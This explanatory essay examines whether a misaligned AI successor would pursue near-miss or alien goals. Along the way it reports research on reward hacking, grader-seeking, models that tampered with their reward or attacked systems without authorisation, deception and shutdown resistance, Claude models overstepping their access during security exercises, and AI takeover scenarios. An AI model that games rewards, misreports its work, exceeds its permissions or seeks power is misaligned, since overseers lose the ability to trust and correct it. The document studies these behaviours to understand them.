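Even if the Assistant has human-like goals, the network that plays it might have others. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, another dialogue between Simplicia and Doomimir, is about this objection. Doomimir compares a language model to an alien actress. To predict a conversation in a bar, she has to know everything the drinkers know, but she doesn't have to be drunk, and being drunk would only get in her way. He argues that an AI can likewise predict what a nice person would say without being nice.

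Simplicia answers that if the actress never leaves her role, it doesn't matter whether she is really drunk. She also doubts that there is any actress. A network trained on some sums in modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) can learn a method that solves the sums it hasn't seen, and nobody thinks that something else inside the network is only pretending to add. Training on kind behaviour might likewise produce a system that computes kind behaviour.

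Doomimir thinks arithmetic is a special case because it has a single right answer. In his view, training rewards an AI for working out what will make human raters approve, and a model of a nice person is only one of the parts it uses to do this. He compares that model to your beliefs about what your boss wants, which don't take over your brain. Simplicia replies that this assumes an agent with its own aims existed before training. Doomimir concedes that he isn't describing GPT-4, but he expects powerful AIs to search for ways to achieve goals, and he expects training to push them toward doing so.

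Simplicia has the better case about the models available when the dialogue appeared, because Doomimir cites nothing they did that only a hidden actress could explain. *Why do we assume there is a real shoggoth behind the LLM?* similarly asks what evidence there is that the network is a mind and not just the material from which characters form. (A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and AI researchers often draw a language model as one wearing a friendly mask.) But Doomimir's argument is mainly a forecast about the kind of AI a successor would be.

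To predict what an AI would do with a galaxy, we need to know whether the human-like character it plays (the mask) or the underlying system (the monster) took over. The character would have goals from human writing, while the underlying system could have alien goals, however human the character had seemed. The distinction may not matter to someone who is only trying to prevent the AI from escaping.

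Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities and don't claim to know which is right. At one extreme, the network has its own inscrutable goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. At the other, the network runs the character the way an operating system runs a program, and has no goals of its own. In between, post-training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters. If developers rewarded a chatbot for keeping users engaged, this mechanism could learn to pick whichever character held a user's attention, even if none of the characters had that goal. The resulting goal would be a proxy learned in post-training, and Marks and colleagues expect it to be fairly predictable.

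Their own observations do little to support the idea of a monster with alien goals. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. An agent with its own agenda might have done something more purposeful. In another test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's side of a conversation in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model likes and one it strongly dislikes. In one example, it wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. The pretrained version typically gave the two results about equal probability.

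So the Assistant's preferences can influence text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. The network itself may have acquired those preferences, or the character's traits may have spread to everything the network writes. Either way, the preferences were the Assistant's, and the test showed no sign of separate, alien ones.

Marks and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect goals to remain with the characters a network simulates. By the end of pretraining, a network can already simulate many agents with different aims, and adapting one of them is simpler than developing a new agent from nothing. They compare this to evolution, which produced wings and flippers by modifying the same forelimb. But networks with no pretraining have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, which shows that training can produce goal-directed behaviour without characters to build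 on. Marks and colleagues saw no sign that the persona selection model became a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they think it could become much less useful as that expansion continues.

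## Does training for success on hard tasks pull goals away from human ones?

A language model begins post-training with a large stock of human characters, but developers then reward it, on an ever larger scale, for succeeding at hard tasks. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that enough of this training can undermine the human values a model seemed to have. He says developers make AI by repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, which produces a system that nobody designed in detail or fully understands. This process is so unlike the one that produced human minds, he argues, that we can't assume an AI will follow human principles by default or extend them to new situations as a human would.

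*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) interprets this to mean that AI is best understood as something like an alien lifeform. Pachocki's claim is more limited. An AI could apply human principles in an inhuman way and still have a near-miss goal. Its unusual origin removes one reason to expect human-like goals, but doesn't by itself make alien goals likely.

### Goal alignment and value alignment

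Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. An AI has goal alignment if it tries to accomplish the goal people set for it, which includes working out what they meant and whose instructions take priority. It has value alignment if it holds general principles, such as honesty and love for humanity, and acts on them sensibly when its instructions conflict or its situation is new. The two overlap because an AI that really cares about a goal has to consider the values of the people who set it. Value alignment matters more for a successor, because once an AI has taken over, nobody can set its goals and what it does depends on the values it already has.

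Pachocki sees a weakness in each of the main ways developers try to instil values. One is to reward a model when its actions fit a written specification. This works well on average, but it depends on training covering the right situations and on the model applying the lesson in other situations. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, they respected a limit on manipulating people but overstepped other limits, against the spirit of values they had learned elsewhere.

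Developers can also steer the model toward well-behaved characters it learned in pretraining. Pachocki doubts that this would survive enough further optimisation. If developers train a model whose reasoning seems aligned to achieve very hard objectives, it can learn to distort that reasoning to allow whatever the objectives require.

In *An alien mind Jakub Pachocki warns us*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Pachocki treats character training as choosing an existing personality, when Anthropic is trying to shape a new one. He accepts that a Claude model used motivated reasoning in recent incidents, but thinks all known minds are prone to it and that a good character should resist it better than a set of rules would.

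*What Values May an AI Learn?* also suggests that language models probably owe much of their niceness to having started from human reasoning, and that this starting point might matter less the longer reinforcement learning continues. That would be a different kind of change from the one Pachocki describes. A model that bends its reasoning toward convenient conclusions still thinks about harm and honesty. If the human starting point faded altogether, the model's goals could be much stranger.

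### How reward hacking works

Developers score a model's work with user ratings and automatic tests, which rarely capture everything the developers want. A model is reward hacking when it finds an unintended and undesirable way to score highly. Rogero (2026) gives some early examples in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. A boat in a racing game went in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. A simulated claw fooled a human judge by hovering in front of a ball it was supposed to grab.

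In most of the game and grid-world experiments, the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. In reward hacking, the reward itself is faulty, so each success reinforces behaviour that developers didn't want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that today's models can reason about how developers evaluate them, which makes hacking more than a set of isolated bugs.

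A model may hack its reward even when it has been told what the developers want. In tests published in 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, a model hacked 80 percent of the time under the original instructions. It hacked 70 percent of the time when the instructions also asked it not to reward hack, and 95 percent of the time when they asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. These differences may be due to chance, but neither request came close to stopping the behaviour.

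### The goals that hacking could leave

Reward hacking doesn't show that a model has reward as a goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of a model that skips difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without reasoning about how it will be scored. If such habits did develop into a terminal goal, there are at least four plausible candidates for what that goal would be.

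| Terminal goal | Why training might produce it | How near its content is to the creators' values |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | Finished tasks usually earn reward | Near: people value finished work, though mostly for its results |
| Passing tests | Tests often determine the score | Further: people want a pass because it is evidence of good work |
| Reward itself | Working out what earns reward helps on every task | Far: a number that people use to train the AI |
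| Power | Access and resources help with many tasks | Near to a common human vice, far from what the creators intended |

An AI that wanted to finish tasks would care about some of the same things as the people who set them. But if the task were to write software for a hospital, the people would want patients to get better, while the AI might want to finish the software even if there were no patients left. The goals of an AI that wanted to pass tests would be even further from human ones, because it could satisfy itself with tests that measured nothing useful.

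Power is the hardest goal to classify as near-miss or alien. Training could reward a model for acquiring power as a means to other goals until the model valued it for its own sake. This would be a near miss of human values, like megalomania, but a species that cared little about status might find the same goal alien.

Rewards can also have stranger effects. Rogero describes how OpenAI tried to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, using a reward model that happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, and OpenAI used their answers to train later models, several of which seemed to mention goblins obsessively. This was a habit of speech and probably not a terminal goal. But if an AI acquired a terminal goal this way, the goal could be about something that none of its creators valued, even if that thing came from human folklore,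 as goblins do.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model aims to please its grader, the automatic process that scores it, or to help the user. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, to give the copies different beliefs about the grader. In one copy's documents, the grader favored one style of code and the company's leadership favored another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

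The documents had to describe the grader as disagreeing with someone else because models tend to assume that authorities agree. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues then compared how often each copy used a feature f:

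gap = R(grader wants f, rival doesn't) − R(rival wants f, grader doesn't)

R is the share of answers that contain f. The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader and −1 for one that always follows the rival. As a check, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

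They applied the method to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their preferences among users, the leadership and European law changed comparatively little.

The researchers found a similar trend in a test of honesty, in which a model had promised a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when they said it rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an early version, the rates were 40 and 24 percent, a gap of 16 points.

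This is good evidence that one large training run made a model more responsive to its grader. Anthropic has made some similar observations. Its report on Claude Fable 5, cited by Højmark and colleagues, found that the model increasingly distinguished between training environments that were easier and harder to hack. When Anthropic weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

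These findings are less informative about terminal goals. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish an AI that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from a schemer that seeks it to protect some other goal, which could be anything from kindness to making paperclips. They also studied models before safety training, and that training might change the result. They doubt that it would reliably remove reward-seeking, though, because there is nothing for training to correct when a model correctly predicts what the grader wants.

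### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

According to Rogero, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learning to hack in production training drastically increased a model's deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback then removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

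They also found that the effect was weaker if developers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable. Rogero says the reason is poorly understood, but the finding fits the persona selection model, since cheating with permission, like writing insecure code on request, doesn't suggest malice. On this account, hacking would lead to a familiar kind of villain with near-miss goals.

A larger experiment had a different result. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew could be hacked. They think a real training run could plausibly look like this if Anthropic hadn't worked hard to prevent hacking. In simulated tests, the trained model attacked computer systems without authorisation, tampered with its own reward and gave dangerous advice to satisfy a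 grader. Before this training, it had never carried out unauthorised attacks.

When there was no clear grader and no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving, the same model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond its current task. They describe it as an AI that seeks reward within a single episode of work. This suggests that reinforcement learning had added a motive that drove its behaviour in certain situations, but had left much of its earlier character in place.

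An AI that stops caring about reward when a task ends has little use for vast resources. If it took over a civilization, it would probably do so to get a high score on its current task. Successors may therefore be more likely to come from AIs with longer-lasting goals. This experiment did not find such goals, but the model could have had them without showing them. One of the researchers warned that ordinary behavioural tests made it very hard to tell that the model was misaligned at all.

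### How training bends a model's reasoning

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested something close to Pachocki's prediction. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small reasoning model, a character based on five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, support America and prefer certain cheeses. The original model lacked the preferences about cheese and America, so the researchers could use them to see easily whether training had worked. After training, the model almost always chose the right cheese and the American company.

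The researchers then rewarded models for breaking a rule. In one experiment, models earned reward for answering harmful requests in a particular format but still had to refuse harmful requests in any other format. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 percent of new requests in this format, compared with 60 percent for models with the trained character. After 120 steps, the two rates were about equal.

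The trained character had a clearer effect on how the models justified their answers. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, the models with this character first argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34 percent of its harmful answers and often treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve.

Parts of the character survived. After training that rewarded hacking on coding tasks, the models still hacked less than the original model on written tasks unlike those in training. After training on harmful requests, they lied only slightly more than before, while the original model's lying increased more. But their preference for America often weakened. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference to any of these results.

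Khursheed and colleagues directly rewarded the model for breaking its rules, whereas training on hard tasks usually rewards success, however the model achieves it. Their experiment shows that training can distort a model's reasoning, but not how often ordinary training does so. The rationalisations are also quite human, since a model that argues that its rules allow a small weapon is still treating harm as something that needs an excuse.

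Training can also push a model's reasoning toward safe choices. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), models trained to choose risky options produced excuses when their written instructions called for safe ones, and the reverse happened with models trained to choose safe options. In the main experiments, these excuses became more common as training continued. Reinforcement learning seems to pull a model's reasoning toward whatever it rewards, which could include human values if developers managed to reward them reliably.

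Pachocki thinks recent security incidents involving another company's model were probably a real case of bent reasoning. He doesn't name the model, but his description fits one of four incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026. In these incidents, Claude models were doing security exercises they had been told were simulated, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet, and they gained access to real companies' systems. Claude Mythos 5 kept saying its surroundings were simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise this when shown the same evidence one piece at a time. Mythos 5 usually carried on even when the researchers strengthened the evidence, and stopped only when it was unmistakable.

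This supports Pachocki's claim that a model can reason its way around its values. But Anthropic found no increase in biased reasoning during its reinforcement learning runs, and less of it in newer models. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Adding more alignment training also reduced biased reasoning, so more reinforcement learning doesn't have to make the problem worse.

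### Has misbehaviour served recognisable goals?

Carlsmith thought that AI misbehaviour in the cases known in 2025 had mostly served understandable aims. In his examples, some models deceived people or resisted shutdown in order to help, prevent harm or finish a task. Others had switched to another human-like character, and some perhaps wanted power or survival for its own sake. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange goal, but he warned that this could change quickly.

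The reports from 2026 mostly support his view. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. It also recalls an earlier business test in which Claude Fable 5 justified price fixing, which the model had previously called unethical. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code, helped with fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers, all of which people also do.

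METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an AI agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In 25 of the 44, the agent exceeded its task and deceived someone. METR scored how serious these actions were but didn't classify the agents' motives, so the list is only a partial check on Carlsmith. METR also can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

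The 2026 evidence adds the desire for a grader's approval to the motives Carlsmith listed. This desire is easy to understand but unlike most human values, which shows a limit to his observation. The known cases are evidence against AIs having goals that nobody could describe, but they don't show that an AI's goals are close to human values.

Carlsmith also concedes that some models' written reasoning looks strange. Transcripts from a study of scheming by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, gave him a "fairly creepy" sense of an alien mind, though he considers their meaning an open question. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) suggests a less alarming explanation. Training a model on written examples of reasoning penalises it for departing from normal language, but rewarding it only for a correct final answer does not, so its reasoning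 can drift into odd grammar and private vocabulary, and even familiar words can change their meaning.

A model could therefore write very strangely while pursuing an ordinary goal, such as solving a maths problem. But because of the same drift, researchers can't assume that a reassuring phrase in a model's reasoning, such as "helping the user", still means what it meant in the human text the model learned from.

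## What kind of world would a slightly wrong goal produce?

The experiments on current AI mostly concern what its goals are about, and they don't show whether a successor with near-miss goals would make a world its creators would want. People who accept value fragility think it wouldn't, because they expect a powerful enough AI optimising even a slightly wrong goal to produce a world worth almost nothing. Nobody has seen an AI reshape the world, so the arguments on both sides depend on thought experiments and simple mathematical models.

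### Human values with a piece missing

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and life stories he couldn't understand, but he thinks this would happen only if something with human values worked to bring it about.

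To show how little has to go wrong, he imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. He also imagines an AI that makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them, though he isn't sure such an AI is possible.

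Yudkowsky argues that most minds would try new things only as much as was useful for finding better options, then repeat the best thing they had found. Humans get bored because evolution happened to make them want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake. A successor without this desire would have no reason to acquire it.

He accepts that losing some other values would do less damage. In a related essay he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important, and suggested that if aliens had evolved just these three, "we might even want to be friends". So even by his standards, a successor could lack many human values and still make a worthwhile world, as long as it kept these three.

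### A theorem about incomplete goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about goals that leave something out. In its model, a person wants more of each of several features of the world. Resources are limited, so past a certain point, getting more of one feature means having less of another. Each feature also has a floor below which it can't fall. The person gives an AI a goal that includes only some of the features, and the AI keeps changing the world to score higher by that goal.

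If the world settles into a final state, every feature omitted from the AI's goal ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the AI could raise its score by reducing that feature slightly and using the freed resources to increase a feature the goal includes, so the state wouldn't be final.

That isn't always a disaster, because the person may gain more from the included features than they lose from the rest. The main theorem gives conditions under which the losses win. Let U(s) be the value of world s to the person, and choose any level u, however low. The AI will eventually push U down to u or below if

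- for every u, the possible worlds with U(s) ≥ u form a bounded set, and
- at least one omitted feature has a low enough floor.

A bounded set here means, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad. Diminishing returns can make the set bounded. Suppose each feature of the world contributes separately to total value and total resource use. The set is bounded if the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as a feature grows, and the resources needed to add another unit of that feature never fall close to zero. Putting more resources into a few features then brings ever smaller gains, which the losses elsewhere eventually outweigh.

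Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the AI's goal because these are easier to measure. As the AI pursues this goal, total value rises at first but eventually drops below where it started.

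How far the total can drop depends on how low each feature can go. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each feature. If no feature could fall below zero, the AI would end with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being. The total would be 14.1, or 71 percent of the best possible result, even though the goal left out half of what mattered. The result could be much worse only if diversity or well-being could fall far below zero. Some real goods, such as music, can't fall below zero, because the worst case is having none. Others, such as well-being, can, because a world can have a great deal of pain as well as no happiness.

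The model also includes two remedies. The person can keep updating the AI's goal before the losses mount, or the AI can leave the omitted features as they were. A website's owners can use the first remedy by changing what the site optimises. Nobody can change a misaligned successor's goal, and that goal may give it no reason to leave anything alone. The theorem therefore fits a successor better than it fits most AI in use today, if the successor optimises a fixed, incomplete goal without limit.

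### Why the kind of error matters

An even smaller model shows how much depends on the form of the mistake. Suppose an AI has one unit of resources to divide between two goods, x and y, which might be happiness and variety. By its creators' standards, the value of the result is

√(xy)

The best it can do is to spend half on each, for a value of 0.5. An AI that counts only x spends everything on x and leaves a value of 0. Another AI counts both goods but gives x nine times as much weight, so it maximises

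0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln y

Because of the logarithm (ln), the AI does not let either good run out. It chooses x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, which leaves a value of 0.3, or 60 percent of the maximum.

| What the AI maximises | x | y | Value to its creators | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(xy), the true value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln y | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 98% |
| 0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln y | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 60% |
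| 0.51x + 0.49y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The AI that maximises 0.51x + 0.49y has almost exactly the right weights, but it does as badly as the one that ignores y. Its goal leaves out the fact that each good is worth less without the other, so it puts all its resources into x, which has the slightly higher weight. A list of what an AI cares about, even with the relative importance of each item, is therefore not enough to predict how good its world would be.

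The result also depends on the creators' values. If the true value were √x + √y, an AI that maximized only x would still achieve 71 percent of the maximum. Yudkowsky's examples are most convincing when the missing value multiplies everything else, as consciousness seems to, since joy that nobody feels is worth nothing. Boredom is a less clear case, because many people would think a trillion copies of one wonderful day are worth much less than a trillion different days, but still worth something.

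Adding a small extra reward can be as harmful as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that must pass through an intermediate state to reach its terminal goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose it can reach the goal only once every 100 steps, so it averages about M/100 per step. If its designers mistakenly also give it M/20 for every step in the intermediate state, it earns more by staying there and never reaching the goal.

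This resembles the agents that kept collecting keys or shields they no longer needed. If training made a successor value power even slightly for its own sake, it might keep accumulating power and never use it for anything its creators cared about. The example shows that a small error can be ruinous, but it requires a particular arrangement of rewards and delays, so it doesn't show that this is the usual result.

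### Would training leave out the nose?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that the errors in a trained AI's goals would be so damaging. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.) An AI trained to have human-like goals may end up with something close to them, and she sees no reason to assume that only a perfect match would be good enough. She also objects that Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of human value, so we can learn little from them about smaller changes. She compares this to a face without a nose, which hardly looks like a face but which AI face generators rarely produce.

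The experiments on trained agents give her objection mixed support. Some of those agents lost whole components of the intended goal, such as the one that mostly pursued yellow things whatever their shape. Language models start with a much fuller picture of what people value, and their mistakes more often look like overweighting one consideration, as when an assistant is too eager to please. If that pattern carries over to successors, their errors would more often resemble the 9-to-1 weighting than the goal that counts only x.

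But generating a face is easier than finding the most face-like image possible. Carlsmith makes a similar comparison with cats. A network can recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs even if its idea of a cat differs somewhat from ours. Making the most cat-like image possible probably requires a more accurate idea, because the search would exploit any mistake. Image generators do give sensible pictures when asked for a maximal cat, but he notes that searching directly for the image that most strongly triggers a network's cat detector might be a better test.

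Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* describes the general argument behind this worry, known as extremal Goodhart. It is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. The true goal and a slightly wrong one may mostly agree on everyday options, but a powerful AI searches a vastly larger set and chooses the most extreme option, where the two goals may no longer be related at all. If they aren't, the fact that a world is the best one by the wrong goal is no evidence about its true value, and we would expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter.

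He doesn't consider this argument airtight, because it leaves open when and why the relationship breaks down. The relationship never breaks down completely for the AI that weights x and y 9 to 1, however many resources that AI has, but it breaks down immediately for the AI with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. Extreme optimisation makes errors in a goal matter more, but not every error causes a total loss.

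### Are humans' values fragile relative to one another's?

Extremal Goodhart applies to two goals however little they differ, so it should apply between people too. Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a life of perfect experiences that weren't real. If Yudkowsky is right that such values would ruin the future, then these people are paperclip maximisers relative to him.

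Moral theories diverge in the same way. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. They agree about much in ordinary life, but if they controlled the universe, a classical utilitarian might fill it with bliss and a negative utilitarian might leave it empty. Scott Alexander compares moral systems to train lines that share a route through the middle of a region and then run to opposite ends. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so one person's ideal future might contain little that another wants.

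A defender of value fragility can reply that people would agree much more if they had time to reflect. Carlsmith regards this as a strong and convenient assumption that nobody has properly defended. Without it, the fragility argument has the absurd implication that you could trust nobody with the future except yourself at this exact moment, since even reading a book or falling in love changes a person's values slightly.

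Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He expects that many people, if given control of everything, would create a far better world than one full of paperclips. If he's right, one person's ideal world can still be good by the standards of someone with noticeably different values, which counts against the strongest form of value fragility. This is weaker evidence about AI, because people share bodies, brains and upbringings that an AI lacks. Because people disagree, a civilization may also have no single set of values for its successor to match. The successor could build a world that some of its creators would love and others would consider worthless.

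### Why a successor is more likely to have fragile goals

In his essay on whether safe AI motivations need to be human-like, Carlsmith accepts a broad version of value fragility for AIs that strongly optimise the long-term consequences of their actions. He thinks other motives can tolerate more error. Suppose developers want an AI to be honest, but it learns a slightly different concept that he calls "schmonesty". The two concepts differ in some strange cases, but the AI may still refuse every dangerous lie it has a real opportunity to tell.

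An honest person doesn't usually search for the most honest action possible. They reject dishonest options and choose among the rest on other grounds. An AI that uses a concept as a filter in this way doesn't seek out the most extreme examples of it. Even if an AI did look for the most "schmonest" action, judged by a somewhat alien version of honesty, that action probably wouldn't involve taking over the world. An AI assistant with somewhat alien motives could therefore be safe.

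This is less reassuring about a successor, which by definition has already taken over. Power takes time to acquire and use, so an AI that cares only about the next hour, or only about following certain rules, has less reason to seek it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many preferences will probably have at least one that more resources could always satisfy a little better. Carlsmith replies that its other motives may outweigh that preference, especially if a takeover would be difficult or might fail. That is a good reason to think many AIs would never try to take over. But if an AI has taken over, its other motives didn't stop it, so it more likely had ambitious long-term goals.

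There could be exceptions, such as an AI that takes over to get a high score on its current task. Companies also have more reason to build AIs that plan for years than AIs that plan for the end of the universe. And we couldn't infer much from a takeover about how close the AI's goals were to its creators' values. Carlsmith points out that even an AI with exactly the right long-term values would have a reason to take control, because it could then do more good. AIs that take over would tend to have ambitious goals, but those goals could be either near misses or alien.

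An ambitious successor might still leave its creators something if it also cared a little about what they wanted. In the two-good example, an AI that used 10 percent of its resources exactly as its creators wished would achieve 10 percent of the maximum value. If the creators mainly wanted long and peaceful lives on their own planet, a tiny fraction of a galaxy might give them nearly everything they wanted. But the AI would have to care about their actual wishes, because if it cared about an altered version of those wishes, the same problem would recur in the resources it set aside for them.

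### Can a near miss be worse than paperclips?

The worst outcome so far has been a world of no value, but Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering describes worse ones. One of his examples, an AI with a minus sign in front of human values, is deliberately extreme. In another, which he considers slightly more realistic, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, and the AI misunderstands happiness a little. It creates minds that suffer from something like depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each would suffer far less than a mind designed for torment, but there could be an astronomical number of them. A paperclip maximiser would not have this reason to create minds.

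Small errors in instructions sometimes do more harm than large ones. During Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, an aide called a fraudulent email "legitimate", having meant to type "illegitimate". Hackers then got into the campaign chairman's account. Tomasik observes that either a correct reply or complete gibberish would have done no harm. He also describes Buddhists who order birds from dealers to set them free. This leads hunters to trap more birds to fill orders that people who didn't care about animals would never have placed.

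Tomasik therefore expects the risk from near misses to rise and then fall as alignment research improves. An AI built with no attempt at alignment is unlikely to end up with values close to human ones, and a perfectly aligned AI would match them exactly. He doesn't claim to know whether humanity has passed the peak.

The danger is a particular problem for someone whose main aim is to prevent suffering. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI with the goal of preventing suffering could remove at most that millionth. If an error reversed the goal, the AI would create as much suffering as it could, nearly a million times what it might have prevented. With these made-up numbers, a one-in-a-million chance of reversal is enough to cancel the benefit. Someone who wants more happiness faces less of this problem, because most futures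 contain so little of the possible happiness that a reversed goal couldn't remove much.

Tomasik has no firm opinion on whether near-miss AIs would cause more suffering than AIs with alien goals. He finds it plausible that many near-miss AIs would cause much more than a paperclip maximiser. He also thinks AIs close to his minus-sign example, even if very unlikely, could be devastating enough to make near misses especially dangerous. But a paperclip maximiser might, without scruple, run simulations of people or animals in terrible pain because the results were useful. An AI that had absorbed human values imperfectly might at least avoid the worst agonies. It might also misunderstand consciousness in a way that led it to create few conscious minds, and so little suffering.

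Forum writers also disagree about how often a misaligned AI would be close enough to cause this kind of harm. One described alignment as a small target surrounded by a region where an AI gets enough right to keep people alive but denies them something essential. Another answered that most failures would be much cruder, and argued that an AI pursuing a proxy such as its own reward would have no reason to keep people around, because even specifying what a person is takes a lot of information. This is plausible for goals about reward or paperclips but less so for goals learned from human writing, since people appear in nearly everything humans write.

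Near-miss goals seem to lead to a wider range of worlds than alien goals. An alien goal might produce a world full of meaningless patterns, which is about as bad as an empty one, apart from any suffering involved in making it. Someone who cares mostly about avoiding suffering might even be content with it. A near miss could be nearly as good as success or much worse than an empty world, because an AI whose goals involve minds, pleasure and justice can also produce pain and punishment.

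### Would an AI closer to us make a better heir?

Some writers think an AI's creators would have reason to welcome certain misaligned successors. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people who dismiss these futures often picture a paperclip maximiser, or assume that an AI will have random preferences unless developers make extraordinary efforts. This claim rests partly on a Twitter poll, which is weak evidence of what people think. But the paper's doubt about random preferences fits the evidence from language models, whose apparent preferences are far from random.

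In 2018 Christiano asked when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He separated whether we should care about an AI's suffering from whether we should be glad to leave the future to it, since an AI might be able to suffer and still be a terrible successor. He warned against thinking of AIs as humanity's children and suggested that a better comparison might be a powerful corporation that is largely indifferent to people in general.

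Christiano's example of a good heir is a civilization that evolves inside a computer simulation. Humans would run the simulation until its inhabitants had nearly reached our level, check that they were cooperative, and then hand the real world over to them. Their values would come from their own history, so they might differ from ours in many details. Christiano thinks a civilization's worth probably doesn't depend on extremely detailed facts about ours. This standard is much looser than Yudkowsky's demand for detailed inheritance, but the heirs would still have to be something like decent.

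Christiano's heirs would also have passed a test before anyone gave them power, whereas a misaligned successor takes power whether or not it would have passed. He still strongly preferred aligned AI because it would give people time to think before making an irreversible choice. A good but unaligned heir was his fallback if alignment proved too hard.

The research group Forethought considers a related case, in which AIs pursue what is objectively good and people find the result alien. It argues that handing over control only has to be better than the likely alternative, which may itself be far from ideal, and that human values will change greatly over long periods even without a handover. It also suggests a compromise in which today's values govern the surrounding region of space and AIs produce as much value as possible further away. These arguments don't help if the AI has merely absorbed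 a distorted version of its creators' morals, but they do show that, for anyone who thinks some things are good regardless of who wants them, a world can be alien to us and still have value.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks small differences in values aren't that bad. He guesses that a future under human control would keep about two thirds of the value of a future run according to his own considered values, and that a future under a misaligned AI would keep about one ninth. These estimates leave out any trade with distant civilizations. When he includes trade, he attributes perhaps half the value of misaligned AI control to it and half to what the AI itself would want.

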